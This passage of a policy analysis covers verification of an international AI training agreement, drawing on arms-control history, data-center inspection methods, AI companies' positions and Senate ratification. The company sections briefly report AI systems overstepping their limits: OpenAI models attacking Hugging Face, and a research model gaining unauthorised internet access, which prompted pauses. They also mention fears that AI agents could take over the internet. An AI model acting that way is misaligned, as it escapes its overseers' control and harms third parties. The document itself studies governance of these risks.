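Several of the 24 technologies in their study changed over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. Governments reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Governments often agreed on limits, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
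| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Governments agreed on some, often with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. |

Nuclear technology shows why the second dimension matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use international inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no risk to their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

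The last group is the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall. For this group, they suggest that governments make rules about behavior instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that under such rules a government can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

Vaynman and Volpe leave chips out of their study, but in an appendix they quickly classify some of the excluded technologies and put both semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They do not count this as support for their theory, since governments have had little reason to limit these technologies. The absence of past agreements on chips is therefore poor evidence that an AI agreement would fail.

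AI's place in the grid also varies by stage of development. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by a researcher at OpenAI, applies the two dimensions to a model's inputs and capabilities, the products companies build on it and how people use them. Hickey finds military and civilian uses hard to separate at every stage. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could be adapted for battlefield triage, and computing power for climate research could also run military simulations. Among the inputs, Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling the uses apart.

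An agreement on training may not need to distinguish civilian from military AI. A compute threshold would apply to every large run, whether for a chatbot or for the army, so inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones. That is still difficult if an operator disguises training as ordinary service to customers, but it is easier than guessing what a model is for. In this respect, AI would become more like warships and aircraft, on which governments did reach agreements. But AI would still be integrated into both civilian and military work, so inspectors could still learn too much.

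### The anti-satellite talks

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. President Jimmy Carter made a verifiable ban official policy in May 1978. His advisers had warned in August 1977 that verification "would be extremely difficult" because so many spacecraft built for other purposes could also serve as weapons.

American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons opened in Helsinki on June 8, 1978, and continued in Bern and Vienna the next year. State Department historians write that disagreement over what counted as an anti-satellite capability hampered the talks, as did Moscow's insistence on covering the American space shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to think of a way for Soviet inspectors to confirm that it was. The Americans, in turn, suspected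 that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that these disputes had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the period of better relations. That may be too strong. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow records that in May 1979 the secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna round was making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. Diplomats tend to sound optimistic, but delegations do not usually start a joint draft if they think agreement is impossible. The presidents signed SALT II in Vienna that June without an anti-satellite agreement.

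In August 1981, four months after the space shuttle's first flight, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. Stearman's *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon* (1981), a White House memo, agreed with the State Department that the shuttle's performance might have prompted the proposal. It added that Moscow tended to seek arms control when it saw the United States moving ahead.

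President Reagan turned down formal negotiations in March 1984. His administration's report to Congress said that the overlap between weapons and other spacecraft made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. Soviet inspectors would need access to American spacecraft to settle any doubts, which could expose secrets and harm civilian uses of space. The two governments discussed talks again that summer but disagreed over whether a halt to testing should come first. According to an August statement in the Reagan Library, Washington was willing to discuss restraints during negotiations but not to accept them as a precondition.

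The United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on space weapons in Geneva in 1985. American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection for any ban but would not accept the risk of admitting Soviet inspectors. The last round ended in 1989 without an agreement, although by then the two governments had worked out elaborate inspections for missiles.

The case supports the idea that leaks can block an agreement, since American officials said so. But they had other reasons to refuse. Reagan's covering letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) also mentions the threat from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet weapons. A country that wants to be able to destroy such satellites has a reason to reject even a ban it could verify perfectly. Reagan had also started a missile defense program in 1983 that might have put weapons in space. The shuttle dispute is probably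 the part of this case that most resembles what would happen with AI. Moscow would not accept a ban that left out the shuttle, and Washington could not include it because it was the most important American civilian spacecraft.

### How the INF Treaty kept secrets

The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles began with a similar deadlock. These missiles traveled on trucks that could move at night, so satellites could not count them as they had counted silos. According to Coe and Vaynman, in the first round of talks, which collapsed in 1983, the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover.

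American officials had not thought hard about what their inspection proposal would mean in the United States, partly because they expected Moscow to reject it. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, to look more willing than the Soviet Union. Once agreement became possible, the armed forces and intelligence agencies realized that Soviet inspectors could ask to see stealth aircraft, radar and the machinery in weapons plants. Some officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections at all, and Washington then dropped its own demand.

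Its replacement was much narrower. The same Soviet factory assembled the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's exits, and Sandia later built a full-scale test site. Engineers developed an X-ray device that could measure a missile's second stage as it left the factory in its closed canister. Inspectors could tell that the missile was not an SS-20 without seeing how the SS-25 worked.

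American experts had to explain the imaging device, CargoScan, in detail to their Soviet counterparts, who remained suspicious after the treaty took effect. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. The treaty also limited exposure by ending the inspections after 13 years.

Besides the device, the agreement depended on Soviet leaders changing their minds about what they were protecting. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the old secrecy had served to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". The Soviet Union later proposed inspections inside missile factories, which was more than the United States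 wanted.

The two governments also accepted imperfect verification. American officials knew that Moscow could hide some violations, but they thought the risk was tolerable for a treaty that eliminated the missiles. Verification was still the main open issue in November 1987, less than a month before the signing, because Washington wanted to keep some of its own sites closed.

Unlimited access to Chinese data centers would be a poor opening demand for the United States unless it had first decided what Chinese inspectors could see at data centers in Virginia or Texas.

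### One data center, several kinds of secret

A data center might have 100,000 AI chips, with some used to answer customers' questions, some to train a laboratory's next model, and some for Defense Department work. An inspector wants to know only whether the site has carried out an undeclared training run above the threshold, but each kind of evidence for this would also reveal something else. Daley describes several of the risks listed in the last column.

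| Evidence | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How much computing power the site has | How fast the country could expand its military use of AI |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips did more work than the operator declared | When a laboratory runs experiments, and how often equipment fails |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are training one model | How the company organizes its training |
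| Records of each job | How large each run was | Customers, research plans and military work |
| Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether a declared run followed the rules | The company's methods, and possibly the model itself |

The disclosures lower in the table would give away more. Chip numbers are sensitive, but governments have exchanged comparable figures about missiles. A copy of the model weights would give away what the laboratory had spent billions of dollars to make.

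The United States has more to lose than China from leaks about training methods because its companies are ahead. But China's government is more secretive in general, so foreign inspectors would learn more there just by being present. The CIA noticed the same imbalance with the Soviet Union in 1951. It thought Moscow would gain heavily from inspecting American atomic research, about which it knew little, while the United States would gain more from seeing ordinary conditions in a closed country.

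The INF approach would be to ask one narrow question and arrange the building so inspectors could answer it from the perimeter. The operator could put large training runs in one hall and everything else in a second hall wired with the slow connections Scher and Thiergart suggest. Inspectors would check the cables in the second hall but not the work done there. The Defense Department could use that hall without disclosing its work, unless it wanted to train a large model of its own.

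Separation costs money because companies like to move chips between tasks. Suppose customers leave 30,000 of the 100,000 chips idle for eight hours each night, and the company now uses them for training during those hours. Ending that use would be equivalent to losing 10,000 chips running around the clock. Better planning could avoid some of the loss at a new site, but existing sites would need new wiring.

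For a site like this, an agreement to give notice of large training runs looks feasible without serious leaks. An agreement that also regulated how companies trained their models would depend on methods for checking the code and data without revealing them to anyone.

### Checks that reveal only the answer

Engineers have three main ways to build such a check, and a practical system would probably combine them.

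The simplest technique is a digital fingerprint. A computer turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and any change to the file produces a different string. The operator could give inspectors a fingerprint of its records every day while keeping the records private. If the inspectors later asked to see a particular day's records, they could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed them. Software companies already use fingerprints to check that files are intact, so the technique is mature. A fingerprint cannot show that the records were true when the operator made them.

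A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a color-blind friend that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

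With a modest calculation, an operator could prove that no job in its records exceeded the threshold without disclosing the size of any job. Proving that a company trained a whole model in a particular way is much harder, because producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself. A proof based on false records would still be mathematically valid, so inspectors would need tamper-resistant devices on the chips to make sure that the records were true.

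The third method is a sealed computer that examines the secret material and reports only "pass" or "fail". The INF sensor was similar, but it showed inspectors an image. Neither side would trust a computer that the other had built alone. One remedy is to build several identical computers, choose one at random for the inspection, and let each side take others apart. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on sealed devices of this kind for nuclear warhead material from 1996 to 2002, but never used them under an agreement.

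Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if inspectors get enough of them. Ten can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If inspectors could pick a different threshold for each question, they could soon work out the size of a training run almost exactly. The agreement would have to fix the questions and limit how often inspectors could ask them. But if reports came only every three months, a 90-day training run might finish before the next one arrived.

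Daley uses "filterability" to mean separating proof of compliance from everything else, with evidence that lets the host check what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it still conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile government. Fingerprints are ready and proofs work for small calculations, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system can withstand a state that is trying to cheat or spy.

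### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that commercial AI can be inspected without giving away secrets. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections. These make the first government more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

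AI could help inspectors learn secrets faster, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also draw conclusions from data that looked harmless when the host handed it over. A series of simple compliance certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. Inspectors can also store the data and analyze it years later with better software. A cautious host would therefore assume that the other side will eventually learn everything it can from whatever the host discloses.

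Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this could happen. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 30% saved the agreement as long as the leak stayed at 1. When the leak grew to 2, the agreement failed even with the better detection.

Daley's political argument draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal. But digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult, and how much the danger mattered depended on uncertain assumptions. The treaty that year left out underground tests, the ones that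 would have required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly cite every new way to split up or disguise a training run.

Better technology can reassure inspectors while showing them less. The sensor used under the INF Treaty did this, giving American inspectors the assurance they wanted. Whether a new instrument helps depends on its purpose. A device that checks only one thing can reduce both doubts about compliance and leaks of secrets, while general-purpose analysis of everything a data center produces may increase both.

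A second reply is that much of the spying would happen anyway. China will study satellite images of American data centers and read American job advertisements whether or not it signs an agreement, so only the additional leak from inspections counts against one. Daley accepts that no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. The additional leak could still be large if the other information was useful only when combined with inspection data.

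Some AI secrets lose their value quickly. If Chinese companies are about seven months behind American ones, a training method that reaches them a year late may be worth little. Governments could give inspectors only totals at first and release the most sensitive records later. A delay would not protect information about a data center's capacity or weak points, which could stay useful for as long as the building stood.

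Politics can also push the cycle in the other direction. In 1986 Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections, and American officials decided that they could tolerate some undetected cheating. These were political judgments, not technical findings. Two governments can settle for less certainty if they want an agreement badly enough, but otherwise opponents of an agreement will always find another way that someone might cheat.

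Daley still recommends that governments set standards before positions become fixed, test systems against agreed threats, and have a panel that both sides trust examine the sensitive results. He points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test ban treaty's monitoring system. Methods for AI would need much faster cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with exercises that each country runs separately.

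The United States could start a trial inspection without China. An American data center would send one team the certificates and sensor readings that Chinese inspectors would receive. The team would combine these with public sources and try to work out the company's methods, research schedule and military work. A second team would try to do the same using public sources alone. The difference between their results would show what real inspections would give away.

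## Whether AI companies would support an agreement

Such a trial needs a company willing to lend its data center, and a real agreement would need many companies to cooperate for years. In the closest precedents, chemical makers backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, while drug makers resisted the inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why chemical makers backed the 1997 treaty

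The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had almost 200 members, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries about the treaty, and that protecting confidential business information had been its top priority. Over nearly 20 years the CMA helped develop the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and it tested them repeatedly before endorsing the treaty.

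Those rules were narrow. About 2,000 American plants would have to report, most of them on a three-page form covering little more than their location and rough output. Only about 200 would also face inspection, and the Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites a year. Oil refineries, breweries and plastics makers were exempt. Companies could help negotiate what inspectors would see at their plants, and the government could reject individual inspectors in advance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1996) noted that an annex also barred inspectors from revealing anything they learned that was irrelevant to a violation.

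The chemical companies made ingredients for medicines, pesticides and fire prevention. Others could turn these ingredients into chemical weapons, but the companies did not make such weapons themselves, so the treaty banned nothing they sold. Although inspections were a nuisance and a risk, they did not threaten the business.

Staying out of the treaty did threaten some of the chemical industry's sales. Members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with nonmembers, a rule the United States itself had demanded to pressure hostile governments. By late 1996 enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect the following April with or without the Senate's approval, and the restrictions would then have applied to trade with American companies. A senator put the likely loss at $600 million a year, out of $60 billion in chemical exports (Congressional Record, 1997). That was less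 than 0.2% of the industry's total sales of $365 billion, but complying would not cost much either.

Support was not unanimous. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned the committee that an inspector could steal a sample by wiping a surface with a handkerchief. She submitted a letter from the president of Sterling Chemicals, although another Sterling executive had just signed the CMA's letter of support. *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore, 1997), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that arms control would reach inside private American businesses for the first time. The treaty's opponents also said that the CMA spoke only for large companies. But according to *Business backs the CWC*, a leaflet from the treaty's supporters, the main small-business federation denied opposing the treaty, and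 one of its officials said its members were "not going to be impacted". The Senate approved the treaty that month, with 28 conditions.

### Why drug makers resisted the biological protocol

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and members could request investigations of suspected violations.

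The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, testified in 2000 that such rules would mostly affect drug companies. The companies worried about trade secrets, the cost of inspections and their reputations. Their secrets were unusually easy to steal, because a company may spend years developing the strain of microbe that makes its product, and an inspector who took a few cells could grow more. Even an inspection that found nothing could hurt a company's reputation, because customers might remember only that someone had looked for germ weapons at its vaccine plant.

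The industry's main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), was prepared to accept investigations of suspected violations but not routine visits. The Congressional Record shows that PhRMA had also asked the Senate to approve the chemical treaty. *Industry, business support CWC*, another leaflet from supporters, lists the biotechnology companies' association among that treaty's backers.

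On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments in Geneva that the United States could not support the biological protocol even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats, would expose American research on defending against germ weapons, and would put companies' secrets at risk. He also feared that it would weaken export controls. That September, *The New York Times* reported that, to study the threat, the government had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. American officials considered this legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. The protocol talks never resumed.

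Business secrets were therefore one reason among several, and probably not the decisive one. If PhRMA had endorsed the text, the administration would still have doubted verification and wanted to protect its defense research. The industry probably had more influence in the 1990s, when its resistance encouraged American negotiators to ask for fewer and less intrusive visits. Those changes weakened the protocol, which let the next administration argue that it was too weak to be worth the risk.

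### How AI compares

The biological protocol, like the chemical treaty, banned nothing that the companies sold. An industry can therefore resist an agreement that bans none of its products. The two agreements differed more in the cost of staying out, the companies' role in writing the rules, and how easily inspectors could leave with something valuable.

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol | Notice of large AI training runs | Cap on AI training |
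|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on products | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Blocks larger models |
| Cost to companies if the United States stays out | Lost exports | None | None yet | None yet |
| Industry's part in the rules | Helped to write and test them | Pressed for narrower ones | Early proposals | Early proposals |
| Main secrets at risk | Production processes | Microbes used in production | Research plans | Training methods and model weights |

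The penalty in the chemical weapons treaty worked because the treaty was going to start without the United States. An AI agreement could not start that way, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Foreign governments could still refuse to buy American models not covered by an agreement, but Washington would probably treat that as a trade dispute.

AI companies are more likely to face penalties at home than abroad. They may compare an agreement with other actions American officials might take, such as the export controls that kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. State laws and lawsuits add to the uncertainty. A company that expected more unpredictable restrictions might prefer written limits that also applied in China.

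AI companies are better placed to help write the rules than the drug companies were. They invented many of the tests that inspectors would use, and their staff understand the data centers. But they lack the Chemical Manufacturers Association's long experience of trying out inspections by foreigners.

### The commercial stakes

A cap on training would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that *Fortune* summarized in December. The company reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.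 Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share offering described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

A price of $1.4 trillion is 28 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. If investors would pay only eight times revenue for a company that could never train a larger model, OpenAI would be worth $400 billion, so about 70% of the $1.4 trillion depends on growth that a cap might prevent. The multiple of eight is a guess, but any plausible multiple gives a far larger loss than the chemical industry faced.

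Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centers. If a cap led customers to buy 10% fewer chips, Nvidia would lose more than $10 billion in sales each quarter. The largest cloud companies are also borrowing heavily to pay for data centers, which they need customers to fill. The Bank of England expected these companies to issue more than $300 billion in bonds this year.

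Some of this business would survive a cap. Companies could keep selling the models they had, they would still need chips to run them, and they would save the cost of ever larger training runs. Competition would be a greater problem for the leading companies. Chinese developers are months behind, so they could soon train models as large as the cap allowed. If they then gave the weights away, as they often do now, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to charge much for models that were only slightly better.

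Industries have sometimes accepted a ban on something they sold. DuPont was the largest maker of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phases out, but those chemicals brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the company expected to sell the replacements. AI developers would have no obvious replacement for larger models under a cap. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have other big businesses, such as advertising, office software and retail. On commercial grounds alone, they should find a cap easier to accept than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have talked more about limits than almost anyone else in the industry.

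### What the companies have said

Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a warning. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whether or not its competitors did.

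In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He welcomed the incident channel with China but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic therefore backs an incident channel and some negotiated restraint, but not a halt like the one in the Berkeley draft.

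OpenAI has suggested something closer to arms control. In 2023 its leaders proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Its latest proposals begin with the companies. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until researchers had better ways to monitor AI. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan in which laboratories agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before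 each increase in capability.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested an international research center and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, talks more about the benefits of selling American chips everywhere, including in China.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House accord of September 29. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were already accepting responsibility, as Basu reported. By signing, the companies agreed in principle to outside scrutiny, but the accord gives Chinese inspectors no role and sets no limit on training.

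### What they have lobbied for

Companies have mostly lobbied on domestic rules and chip exports, not treaties. Their lobbying still shows which restrictions they will fight when a law has a real chance of passing.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but in 2025 he told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI that year, but Meta refused.

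Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to resist agreements on dangerous capabilities. A rule requiring them to recall a model or monitor its use would end open release of the models it covered. They could more easily accept an incident channel or a requirement to give notice of training runs.

Nvidia has campaigned against chip export controls and against compulsory tracking devices or remote shutoff switches in its chips. But it has developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are. This falls far short of giving inspectors a register, but it suggests that the company objects more to compulsion and lost sales than to the technology. Nvidia might support an agreement that traded Chinese restraint for American chips, because the agreement would reopen a large market.

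Cloud companies have taken different sides depending on which companies a rule would burden. In 2024, industry groups objected when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. An agreement on notice would require something similar. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill that would have made Nvidia offer its best chips to American customers before selling them to China. The bill would have hurt Nvidia's sales and helped the cloud companies obtain chips.

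Amodei wants stricter export controls while the United States talks to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. These controls mostly restrict Chinese developers and American chip sellers, not Anthropic.

Political spending follows a similar pattern. By early 2026 a group called Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million, largely from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to support candidates who preferred light national regulation to separate state laws. Meta set up its own political committees, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Brockman's donations are consistent with his later call for limits on superintelligence, but they helped candidates who wanted less regulation in the meantime. None of this spending concerned a treaty with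 China, and a serious proposal for a cap would probably attract much more.

### What they have done

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a pause in some of its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company has adopted since.

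Between the two pauses, Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The article also reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing research, because it can use the idle chips to serve customers. This makes the pause weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice, though it does not prove that the company paused for commercial reasons.

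*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

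The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its advantage while other companies keep working, so the world gains little time. Even a company that cares only about safety therefore has a reason to want a binding agreement.

### Would the leaders welcome rules that bind their rivals?

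Economists have long observed that a company may support a costly regulation if it costs competitors more. Suppose that evaluators and audits cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, made this argument against the chemical weapons treaty. He told the Senate committee that large companies are good at dealing with officials, which makes it harder for smaller companies to compete.

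A company that designs a rule can tilt it in its own favor, so rivals would want to check each other's drafts. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with a lower score meaning better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split the same words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,040 units, but one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. The first has an error of 0.80 per token and the second 0.65. A limit that barred scores below 0.70 would rule out the second model but not the first, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring the error per word or per character would remove the bias, and Pachocki did say that the limits should use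 other measurements too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it asked for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, nevertheless welcomed the plan.

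Self-interest explains support for audits better than support for a cap, because audits burden small companies most, while a cap first stops the company closest to it, usually the leader. If Anthropic and OpenAI mainly wanted to hold back Chinese competitors, export controls would do so without limiting their own training. Some of Amodei's legislative proposals could also be expensive for Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to impose stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

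A company may still want a limit on itself if its competitors have to obey it too. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Much of their advertising only took customers from one another, so ending it together saved them all money. Congress banned the advertisements instead. AI companies face a similar legal obstacle, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's support. But cigarette makers could keep selling the same product for decades. AI developers would have to believe that customers would keep paying for models that were no longer improving quickly, or that the danger was serious enough to justify the lost sales.

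On the evidence so far, the leading companies would probably support an incident channel, and might support reporting large training runs if the reports revealed little. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept temporary limits that bound all their competitors, including Chinese ones. Chipmakers and investors would strongly oppose a long cap on training, whatever those two companies decided.

### Evidence that would settle it

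A company could show that it was serious by endorsing a treaty text with a numerical limit low enough to forbid a model it already planned to train. Supporting "coordination" commits a company to nothing until someone specifies what developers must give up. Statements to investors would be especially informative, since a company can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic's prospectus already warns that the company's technology could pose catastrophic risks. If the final version also said that the company would support a cap at the expense of its own growth, and investors bought the shares anyway, the commercial objection would look much weaker.

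Lobbying records would provide a second check. If Congress considered a bill to authorize notice of training runs, companies would have to report how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Their letters to committees and their trade associations' testimony would usually show their position.

The chemical industry's example suggests a more practical test. An AI company could let inspectors it had not chosen, including some from other countries, check one training run under agreed rules. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in this direction, but they work under an arrangement the company designed. The CMA learned from its tests that it could tolerate inspections, but an AI company might find that it could not.

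The first months of 2027 may also show how much competition limits restraint. Anthropic plans to begin training in January. If a rival releases a much better model before then and Anthropic still waits until its security and alignment meet the higher standard it has set, its support for slower development will be more credible. If it starts early, senators will have reason to doubt what AI companies say they would accept.

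## Whether the Senate would consent, and at what price

Even with every company's endorsement, an AI treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. Presidents have usually had to make concessions to win the last of those votes. Democratic presidents offered concessions that enough Republicans would accept in 1963, 1997 and 2010, but Clinton failed to do so in 1999.

### 1963: four promises to the military

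The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. President Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, because senators would ask them whether the treaty was safe. The chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better ways to detect Soviet cheating.

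Kennedy accepted all four and confirmed them in a letter to the Senate's party leaders. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, had been skeptical but came out in favor. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of 33 Republicans voting yes.

The concessions made to win the Senate's consent changed what the treaty achieved. It greatly reduced fallout, but the United States carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before.

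### 1997: 28 conditions and a merger

President Clinton had a harder task with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Republicans held 55 seats, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Senator Joe Biden told his colleagues that the bargaining had taken nearly 60 hours, according to a letter reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). The White House spent 30 of those hours with a task force set up by the Republican leader, Trent Lott, and Biden and Helms coordinated most of the rest.

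The two sides agreed on 28 conditions. Several dealt with problems that an AI treaty would raise again:

- If a business refused to admit inspectors, the government would need a warrant. For a routine visit, an administrative warrant would do. For a challenge inspection, in which another country alleges a violation, it had to be a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
- No sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory.
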